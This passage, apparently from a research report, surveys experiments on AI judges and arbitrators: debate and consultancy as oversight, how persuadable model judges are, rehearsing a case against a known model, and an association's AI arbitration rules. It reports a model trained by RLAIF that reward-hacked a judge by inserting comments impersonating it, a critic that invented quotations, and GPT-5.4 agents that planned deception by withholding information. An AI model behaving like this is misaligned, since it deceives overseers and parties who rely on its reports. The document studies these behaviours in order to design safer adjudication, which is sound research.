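The ruling should change along the row with six passes and the row with no inspections, and stay the same along the other two. A judge that rules for the customer throughout the six-pass row is ignoring the standard. A judge that rules for the contractor when only five inspections passed and the standard is 75% is demanding too much proof.

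The researcher should also ask for the probability in a separate run, much as Xu asked about conflict separately from the verdict. If the judge puts the probability at 56% but still rules for a customer who must prove a defect to 75%, it has read the evidence correctly and failed to apply the standard. If it puts the probability at 90%, it has misread the evidence. Some runs should state the standard in words, such as "clear and convincing evidence", since a judge might apply a percentage correctly but misinterpret the legal phrase. Others should offer "undecided" as an answer, to show how often the judge would avoid ruling if it could.

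The researcher should invent the disputes, so that the AI judge can't rely on memory, and run each file many times, because verdicts can change even when the evidence doesn't. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single judge with a vote of five that read the same passages in different orders, and for 8% of claims exactly one of the two was right. Xu found that gpt-oss-120b gave different verdicts on 22% of claims when a different company hosted it, with the same instructions and evidence. A change in the ruling after the burden of proof moves therefore means little unless rulings change more often than they do when the burden stays the same.

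## Does an opponent correct a one-sided record in practice?

An AI judge that applies the burden and standard of proof correctly can still rule for a contractor with defective work if it sees only three passing reports. In theory, a customer who has copies of the failed reports would correct the record by submitting them. Researchers have tested this idea in debates, mostly between language models. An opponent usually helps the judge when both debaters can read evidence that the judge cannot, but the results are mixed when the judge can see everything. No published experiment seems to have tested a debate in which only one side has the documents.

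### A story that the judge cannot read

Most of this research uses QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees only their arguments and the passages they choose to quote, so the debater with the wrong answer has a reason to leave out the passages that show it is wrong.

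In the first experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested one-round and then two-round debates, with people as debaters and judges. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) with debates that ran until the judge chose to stop. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software marked genuine quotations so that nobody could pass off an invented passage as real. In the consultancy version, the judge questioned a single person, who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater.

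Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, even though they saw less of the story in the debates (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). Passages chosen by two opposed people helped judges more than a larger amount of text chosen by one person.

When Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of the mistakes, they found that in 52% of the mistaken consultancies (about 13 of 25), the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. If half of the 96 consultants were defending wrong answers, those consultants hid the key evidence about 27% of the time. The judges knew that the consultant might be hiding something, and they could keep asking questions for a small penalty, but they couldn't make the consultant quote a particular passage.

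The debates had a different weakness. In 46% of those that ended in the wrong answer, the debater defending the right answer failed to use important evidence from the story. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could respond to the other. An opponent who has the whole text may still overlook important evidence or run out of time to quote it.

### AI debaters

The same experiment used GPT-4 as the debater and the consultant, with people as judges, and found no significant difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and it often repeated itself. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

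In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive. Having an opponent made a large difference with these debaters.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy with no help | Accuracy with a consultant | Accuracy with two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
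| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge with no help and one with the full text, while consultancy closed less than 15%. These models are all old, so the gain may be larger or smaller for current ones.

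The human judges' mistakes followed the earlier pattern. In consultancies, judges most often erred because they failed to elicit key quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In debates, they most often erred because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Letting human judges ask questions during a debate did not improve their accuracy.

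Khan and colleagues also used software to verify quotations, and they limit their conclusions to disputes where debaters can provide verified evidence. They note that without it, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Their result therefore covers debaters who withhold evidence, but not those who forge it.

In their broader 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues used nine sets of questions, three of which came with an article that only the debaters could read. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying ability judged. On the questions with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. Gemma 7B did no better with debate than without help. But every judge did best when it read the article itself. An adjudicator that can get the whole record should therefore read it rather than rely on a debate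 about it.

### When the consultant may choose a side

Debate looks better than consultancy partly because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also looked at only the cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the questions with a hidden article, that answer was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with the consultant alone than with a debate. The opponent in a debate made judges better at rejecting wrong answers but also persuaded them to reject some right ones.

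An opponent therefore helps more when the first speaker is often wrong. A contractor in a payment dispute will argue that its work is sound whether or not it is, so the version with assigned answers is the better guide to adjudication. Adding an opponent could do more harm than good when the first speaker is an AI assistant that usually tries to give the right answer.

### Rhetoric with the same evidence

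Debaters can also mislead a judge about evidence that both have. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories that the judges had not read. Each side opened with facts that favoured its own accusation. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's later turns to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, fallacies or extra length.

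Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. The opening facts were the same in every version, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the selection of those facts did. The effect may also be larger than that of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

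The debaters could not introduce new evidence in their final turn. If one side cited a misleading fact in its second turn, the other could reinterpret it but could not answer it with a passage that neither had mentioned. An arbitrator who bans new documents in reply creates the same problem.

### An opponent who has read everything

In all these hidden-text experiments, both debaters could read the entire text. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the same arrangement. Shared access is the most favourable case for relying on an opponent, because either debater can quote whatever the other leaves out. A customer without copies of the inspection reports can't do that, much like a debater who has never read the story.

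Sharing the text also makes an opponent's silence more informative. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when the opponent doesn't refute it, which may be why their debaters needed fewer quotations than their consultants. Silence is much weaker evidence for a claim if the opponent has no documents.

Suppose that an opponent with the documents refutes a false claim 90% of the time and never refutes a true one. A false claim then survives with probability 0.1, so survival has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the claim. At even prior odds, a surviving claim is 91% likely to be true. Now suppose that the opponent has the documents only 30% of the time and cannot refute a claim without them. A false claim survives with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73, the likelihood ratio is about 1.4, and a surviving claim is only 58% likely to be true. An AI judge that does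 not check whether the customer could have answered the contractor may mistake the second situation for the first.

If the customer has no documents at all, results from consultancy probably predict the judge's accuracy better than results from debate. The comparison isn't exact, because a customer can still point out that reports are missing, whereas a judge in a consultancy has no such help.

When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence from the packet, their Tribunal's two proposing models still offered quotations for and against each claim, which suggests that opposing advocates may submit material even when neither has anything useful. The auditors accepted only 8% to 12% of these quotations, compared with about half when the packet contained the relevant evidence. The Tribunal gave clearly fewer unsupported verdicts than a single 9B judge only when its auditor was the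 larger 27B model. Having models argue both sides was therefore not enough without an auditor capable of rejecting irrelevant quotations.

### Debates about public facts

In other recent experiments, the debaters had greater ability or knowledge than the judge but no private evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. A judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

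Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 of 92 people, p = .028). Consultancy did not help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% (from 41 to 39 of 80 people). However, the debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final gap between the groups was about nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

The results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows the models that Carro and colleagues tested without instructing them to hold a particular belief, except for three small open models.

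| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed by more than chance would readily explain. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse after a debate, but it also fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after a consultancy (p = .041), which has no opponent, so the opponent may not have been the cause. All three small open models got worse after a debate, including Gemma 3 4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

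Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. Their AI judges probably knew many of the facts already. An AI arbitrator doesn't already know the facts of a private dispute, so it can gain more from an informed opponent, but an opponent with no documents has little information to give it.

### A critic for a visible answer

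*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic can help a judge check an answer when the judge can see both the task and the answer. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

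The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages each judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 14.0 |
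| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

One-sided advocacy, such as an explanation of a puzzle solution, made judges more willing to accept a solution whether it was right or wrong. In the three pairs that benefited, adding a critic cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and barely changed how often they rejected correct ones. Using two consultants instead of one did not produce the same improvement on the programming tasks.

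The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairs that did not benefit, the judges checked less themselves when there was a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic. With one, it did so only 16% to 31% of the time and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but an arbitrator's operator could test for both conditions before relying on an opponent.

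Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds changed few verdicts. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that three rounds were no better than one. One reply may not be enough in a real dispute, however, because the parties may still have evidence to submit. In the earlier example with six passes, the naive adjudicator reached the right estimate only after the contractor had a second turn.

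### Training a model against a critic

All the experiments so far used already-trained models. Debate was originally a proposal for training AI systems, and training might teach debaters either to argue more honestly or to exploit the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, rewards a model when an AI judge approves of its answers. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of getting better at the task. The judge in this study was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training.

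In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge read it eight times, and the model's reward depended on how often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. In both versions, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to measure progress but not to train the model.

Debate raised peak accuracy on new problems from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers raised it to 77.3%, so debate achieved about 45% of that improvement. The gain was small, but debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, which was the bigger advantage. The baseline model's accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Among other tricks, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and it did this in about 90% of its solutions by the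 time training was 30% complete.

The critic was only partly honest. One of its two main strategies, pointing out skipped steps and unjustified claims, usefully drew attention to what was missing. The other was to nitpick the wording of the problem. In some versions, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode that instruction, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Telling an AI advocate to be candid may have just as little effect if its developer trained it to win.

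The researchers also had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words, because without a limit it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and shortening its responses, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Letting the first model reply improved the judge's accuracy, though both sides relied on bluster. Software that checked quotations, as in the hidden-text experiments, would have prevented the critic from using made-up quotations.

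Other training experiments have had conflicting results on whether debate stops reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) also improved accuracy in mathematics by training with a critic, but that the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the results may differ because the Wells team's problems were easier and its model had already nearly mastered them, which led the team to restrict the model's reasoning.

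### The missing experiment

The evidence on selective disclosure supports only the conclusion that an opponent prevents many of the errors that come from one side choosing the evidence, if the opponent has the same documents and the judge can verify quotations. The experiments with public facts, visible solutions and training are about persuasion and checking, because no debater in them held a document that the judge couldn't see. Cao and Sun model two opponents who control separate pools of evidence, but the debate experiments have not tested that situation.

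A researcher could test this with ten invented inspection reports, using the same pass rates and even prior odds as before. One AI model plays the contractor, sees all ten reports and may submit three. Another plays the customer and receives copies of none, some or all of the ten. Software guarantees that the reports are genuine. In half the disputes, the judge may order the contractor to produce three of the missing reports, which the software picks at random.

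The table shows how often an ideal adjudicator would still rule for the wrong side. It assumes that the contractor submits three passes whenever it can, that the customer submits every failure it has, and that the adjudicator knows how both behave.

| Copies that the customer has | Wrong rulings without a right to demand reports | Wrong rulings if the judge can demand three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 15% |
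| Each report with probability 0.3 | 26% | 13% |
| All ten | 9% | 9% |

The result depends heavily on the customer's copies if there is no right to demand reports, and much less if there is. The existing debates are closest to the bottom row, where an opponent already has everything, so a power to demand documents adds nothing.

Asking questions is a poor substitute for the power to demand documents, as the consultants who hid key passages show. The closest existing work, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), analyses a person who tests one model's claim by choosing which details to check. If the person checks one of a schedule's requirements at random, the model can't steer the check away from a conflict. Likewise, if the contractor claims that the other seven inspections all passed when four failed, demanding three of those reports at random will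 expose at least one failure 97% of the time. However, the paper's simulations tested exam questions, not the production of withheld documents.

The researcher should compare the AI judge's error rate in each condition with the ideal rate for that condition. If the judge is wrong 42% of the time when the customer has no copies, it is doing as well as any judge could with that record. If it is still wrong 35% of the time when it can demand three reports, it is failing to demand them or misreading the results. The AI parties may not behave as the table assumes, so the researcher should count how often each withholds a report and recalculate the ideal rates from those counts.

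Another condition should have no customer. If the judge does better with a customer who has no copies of the missing reports than with no customer, it is benefiting from argument alone, perhaps because the customer mentions that the reports are missing. If it does worse, it may be treating the customer's failure to refute the contractor as agreement.

In a further version, the customer would also hold private evidence, such as photographs of a leak that appeared and then dried up, and could withhold the photographs that showed a dry wall. The researcher could also let the customer choose which reports the contractor must produce. A customer who remembers when the inspector left looking unhappy should find the failures faster than a random draw would.

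## Can parties tailor their case to the AI judge?

If the adjudicator is a language model that anyone can use, a party choosing its evidence doesn't have to guess what will persuade the model. The party can try several versions of its case on that model and file the one that wins. This helps only if presentation can change the verdict. Experiments show that it can, though most of them vary the arguments or the wording and keep the underlying evidence the same.

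### Stronger and weaker advocates on the same facts

Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much verdicts depend on the advocate in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They used 15 appeals in which the judges had disagreed, which suggests that competent lawyers could rule either way. Five came from the US Courts of Appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court.

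Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, under instructions to stay faithful to the facts. Suttle and Lillis then gave 20 AI judges the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates. (Some of the 20 were the same model with a different reasoning setting.) They assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would side with each advocate about half the time. For each pair of advocates,

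persuadability = |wins of one advocate − wins of the other| ÷ (2 × number of trials).

This measure is 0 if the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Adding 0.5 gives the more successful advocate's win rate. The table shows some of the results for advocates who had seen only the facts and the legal question.

| Judge | More successful advocate's win rate, average of all pairs | Win rate in the most unequal pair |
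|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 60% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more thinking | 61% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with thinking | 67% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 70% | 82% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% |

All 20 judges were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. The averages somewhat overstate the effect because the measure ignores which advocate was ahead. With about 100 trials per pair, chance alone would produce an average of about 54%.

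Suttle and Lillis also asked each judge for a verdict without any arguments, then showed it the case again with a single argument for the opposite side. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict 82% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.1, so its low figures in the main experiment don't mean that it had firm views. It probably resisted the stronger advocate there because it couldn't tell which argument was stronger. The one-sided test is also closer to a dispute in which the customer has no answer to the contractor, and Qwen3-32B changed its verdict 93% of the time in that test.

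Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11% of the time in that test, but 55% of the time when the prompt also contained its earlier verdict. Operators should therefore be careful about letting one party comment on a draft ruling.

These results bear only indirectly on selective disclosure, because both advocates argued from the same facts and neither could withhold any. They also don't show that AI judges are worse than human ones. As Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?*, nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable in the same situation. He worries that persuadable AI judges would favour whoever can afford the best advocate.

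### Order, substance and style

A judge's verdict should not depend on which side it reads first. Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% with GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. When shown no arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so two runs would differ in at most 6% of cases. That is too few to explain its changes, so order clearly mattered. Gemini gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two runs could differ in up to 15% of cases, and its 11% may be ordinary variation.

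It would be less worrying if the stronger advocates won because they made better legal points. To test whether they did, Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case and matched it against the same model without the summary. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but its win rate ranged from only 51% to 68%, and only one result was statistically significant. Most judges were also more persuadable on American cases than on Irish ones. Models probably know more American law, so this too suggests that legal substance plays some part, though Suttle and Lillis could not say how large.

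Judges also differed in how often they ruled for the side that made more separate arguments. That side won 59% of the time before Qwen3-8B with thinking, but 43% of the time before Gemini 3 Pro with less thinking. A party that knows which model will decide its case could choose how many arguments to make based on that model's record.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100. Both graduates and the AI judges rated GPT-5.1 highest overall. The AI judges also consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges may share a preference that human lawyers don't have. However, the graduates are a weak standard of comparison because they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

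### Statements to simulated jurors

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested whether a defendant's statement would sway 20 models acting as jurors. The test, JuryBench, contains 500 invented American criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer reviewed. Each case has two alternative defendants with different backgrounds, and twelve jurors whose politics range from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The models gave verdicts with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant offered excuses, expressed remorse or appealed for sympathy.

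| Model | Statement led to a milder verdict | Statement led to a harsher verdict | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | 18.7% | 12.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

Defendants' statements usually didn't change the verdict, but with 15 of the 20 models they made verdicts harsher on average. Expressing remorse helped defendants with DeepSeek's models and hurt them with Grok, where jurors often treated it as an admission. A defence lawyer who knew which model would judge the case could use this to decide whether the defendant should apologise.

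The match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics had the most consistent effect. That result matters less for arbitration, because nobody would give an AI arbitrator a political profile. The defendants' statements contained new information as well as emotion. One defendant explained that she had kept quiet about a murder weapon to protect her family from retaliation, and a juror played by Gemini 3 Flash then acquitted her. A good judge might also change its verdict after hearing that explanation.

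### What makes evidence convincing to a model

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) studied real web pages instead of arguments. Models were given a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one passage supporting each answer. A passage won when the model gave the answer it supported. Edits that made a passage look more relevant to the question raised its win rate substantially. Adding scientific references, adding information or adopting a neutral tone either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. The models included GPT-4, Claude Instant and LLaMA-2, all now long out of date.

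When Wan and colleagues asked the models directly how convincing a passage was, the ratings had little to do with which passages their answers agreed with. A party would therefore have learned more about those models by testing how its evidence affected their answers than by asking them how convincing it was.

Later work found that labels describing an answer's source also affect AI judges' choices. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two answers, and changed only a line about where each answer came from. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, but 42% when the dates were reversed. Both models also preferred answers labeled as human to those labeled as AI or unknown, and GPT-4o favored answers labeled "expert" even more.

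An adjudicator has good reason to trust a real expert's report more than an anonymous one. But the labels in this experiment were arbitrary, and the models never mentioned them in their stated reasons, so a losing party who read those reasons would not know that a label had decided the case.

Submitting more material may not help a party. Kim and colleagues found in experiments that accurate but incomplete evidence slightly raised models' confidence in their answers, while irrelevant evidence mostly lowered it. That effect would favour a contractor who submits three well-chosen reports over one who submits the same reports mixed in with delivery notes.

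### Rehearsing before the judge

Lawyers have always studied judges' past rulings and staged mock trials, but they could not have the judge decide the same case repeatedly in private. AI judges make this nearly possible. The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator that "uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator". One party uploads material for both sides, checks the system's summary of the issues and receives a non-binding decision. The association's *Resolution Simulator* page lists "testing strategies" among the uses.

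Much of this is beneficial. A contractor that sees it will probably lose may settle, and one that sees a gap in its evidence may fill it. But a contractor could also use the same tool to learn that its case does better if it leaves out the failed inspections.

Suppose an AI judge would accept 80% of the versions of a contractor's case if the work is sound and 20% if it is defective. The contractor tries some versions in private and files one that wins, and the judge then gives the same verdict as in the private trial. If the prior odds are even and each version succeeds or fails independently, the results are as follows.

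| Versions tried | Finds a winner with defective work | Finds a winner with sound work | Probability of a defect, given a winning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 99% | 33% |
| 10 | 89% | Almost 100% | 47% |

After a party has rehearsed its case ten times, a persuasive file is almost no evidence that the work is sound. Rehearsal would probably help the party less than this, because real versions of one case share many of the same weaknesses.

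Rehearsal also works only to the extent that the judge rules consistently. If verdicts vary at random between runs, a version that won in private may lose in the actual case. The contractor must also predict what the customer will submit, which is hard if the customer has copies of the failed reports and easy if the customer has no evidence. Rehearsal is therefore most dangerous when the opponent is already weakest.

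### Choosing the model

A party that writes the contract may not need to rehearse its case, because it can name a model likely to favour it. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 real disputes between a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. Human jurors' results were closer to Claude's. When the researchers replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, 11 verdicts changed, 10 of them in the exchange's favour, and the exchange's win rate rose from 86% to 95%.

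Opus 4.8 applied the burden of proof more strictly than Opus 4.7. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant for years, and pointed out that the company had produced no authentication records. Opus 4.7 treated this as strong evidence of fraud. Opus 4.8 also found the company's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still hadn't proved the claim. The two versions in effect gave different weight to missing evidence, so a company that chooses the model may also be choosing how missing evidence is treated.

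### Secret models, random draws and panels

The article proposes disclosing the model and its version, letting parties challenge it, and using panels of several models, possibly drawn at random. Its three writers work for Kleros, a company that resolves disputes with randomly selected human jurors, and they did not test a panel of models.

Keeping the model secret would make it harder for parties to rehearse their cases on it, but a contractor could still rehearse on all the leading models because there are few of them. Secrecy would also stop a customer from finding out that the company had picked a model that favoured it.

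Drawing the model at random after both sides have filed protects better, because neither side can prepare for just one judge, but it also makes luck more important. In the cryptocurrency disputes, at least 11 of the 99 outcomes would have depended on whether the customer drew ChatGPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

A panel reduces the role of luck if its members make different mistakes. The table uses the earlier example of the contractor with defective work. Each of five models wrongly accepts 20% of the versions of the contractor's case, and the contractor either files one untested version or tests ten on every model and files the best.

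| Who decides | Contractor wins without rehearsal | Contractor wins with the best of ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| One known model | 20% | 89% |
| One of the five, drawn at random after filing | 20% | 49% |
| Majority of five, with independent mistakes | 6% | 45% |
| Majority of five, when all five share half of each model's mistakes | 11% | 69% |
| Majority of five, with identical mistakes | 20% | 89% |

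The available evidence suggests that different models make some of the same mistakes. Nearly all of Suttle and Lillis's judges came from a handful of developers, and they all judged GPT-4o a weak advocate. Both models that Marioriyad and colleagues tested favoured recent dates and human authors. Xu's panel of three models, described earlier, still took a side on some claims with conflicting evidence. The jurors in JuryBench, however, reacted to remorse in opposite ways, and a mixed panel would cancel out some of that difference.

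An operator should choose panel members by measuring how often they are wrong on the same cases. Using models from different companies isn't enough. The operator also needs to keep a record of each member's vote, since a three-to-two split is a sign that the case was close.

### A fixed format for submissions

A uniform format is meant to stop parties from winning on presentation. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the advocates followed such a format, working from the same facts and each making one argument of up to 300 words. The more successful advocate still won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge.

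A format works better against specific biases in the AI judge. The operator can run every case twice, reversing the order of the parties the second time, and send it to a human if the verdict changes. The operator can also hide words such as "expert" until somebody has confirmed the person's qualifications. These steps take little effort, but they don't affect which inspection reports the contractor puts into the form.

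### AI parties that keep quiet

AI agents may soon prepare many of these submissions, and an agent might withhold evidence even if nobody tells it to. Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, put four copies of GPT-5.4 in a simulated world where they gathered food and water to keep a settlement alive. Each agent could see only its own region. Every round, it wrote a private plan and could then message the others or stay silent. The instructions never mentioned honesty or deception. Shi varied the agents' goals and ran 50 ten-round games for each combination.

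| Agents' goals | Deceptive messages | Rounds with planned deception | Rounds with unplanned deception | Messages per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All want the settlement to survive | 28.7% | 4.8% | 20.1% | 0.86 |
| Mixed | 19.3% | 10.2% | 12.2% | 0.74 |
| Each wants the most resources | 21.7% | 24.7% | 6.2% | 0.41 |

Competing agents sent fewer than half as many messages as cooperating ones but planned to deceive about five times as often. Depending on the agents' goals, 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message, because the agent had decided to withhold information. Competing agents therefore planned to withhold information, without saying anything deceptive, in at least 15% of their rounds.

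The figures for deceptive messages are less reliable. Shi counted a message as a fabrication if it described a region the agent had never visited, even if the agent was accurately repeating another agent's report. The figures for planning depend on a language model's reading of the private plans, which may not reflect how the agents decided. All these figures come from one model in one game, where withholding information broke no rule.

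Other results suggest the behaviour is not unique to this game. *Do Language Models Deceive?* reports that models in simulated art auctions used deceptive tactics, such as feigned disinterest, in 44% of competitive interactions, again without being instructed to.

But models are not always good at keeping secrets. *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (Center for Autonomy at UT Austin, 2025) reports that in The Chameleon, the word game described earlier, the uninformed player guessed the secret word about 87% of the time because the others' clues revealed too much. However, that game requires every player to give a clue. An agent assembling a case file is closer to Shi's agents because it can omit a document without mentioning it.

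Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, warn that checking messages one at a time cannot detect this kind of withholding. An arbitrator that checked each statement from the contractor's AI agent would not detect it either, because all three inspection reports the agent submitted are genuine.

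## Can an AI adjudicator obtain the missing evidence?

Confirming that the contractor's three reports are genuine doesn't show what the other seven contain, so somebody has to ask for them. Human arbitrators can usually request missing documents. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator has no procedure for doing so, and a smaller private service has one that its developers have not tested.

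### What the association's AI arbitrator sees

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in effect since February, apply to two-party disputes that both sides agree to submit. The service began with construction cases and now also takes commercial ones, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. A case goes through these steps:

1. The claimant uploads a written statement, evidence and legal authorities.
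2. The respondent has 10 business days to upload its own.
3. The claimant has another 10 to reply, and may add evidence.
4. A respondent that has made a counterclaim may then reply on the counterclaim.
5. The AI system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties review and comment on the summaries.
6. The system drafts a ruling, and a human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it and signs it.

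In the fifth step, the parties check that the system has understood their submissions, but they don't certify that those submissions are complete. A contractor could truthfully confirm that the system had summarised its three passing reports correctly, even if the contractor had withheld failing ones.

The AI system and the human arbitrator may consider only what is in the parties' submissions. The rules neither authorize nor forbid either of them to order documents or draw an adverse inference. The association or the human arbitrator decides how to handle situations the rules don't cover, so a human arbitrator could perhaps ask for the seven reports. There is little time to do so, because the ruling is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, and the association may extend this only in unusual and exceptional circumstances.

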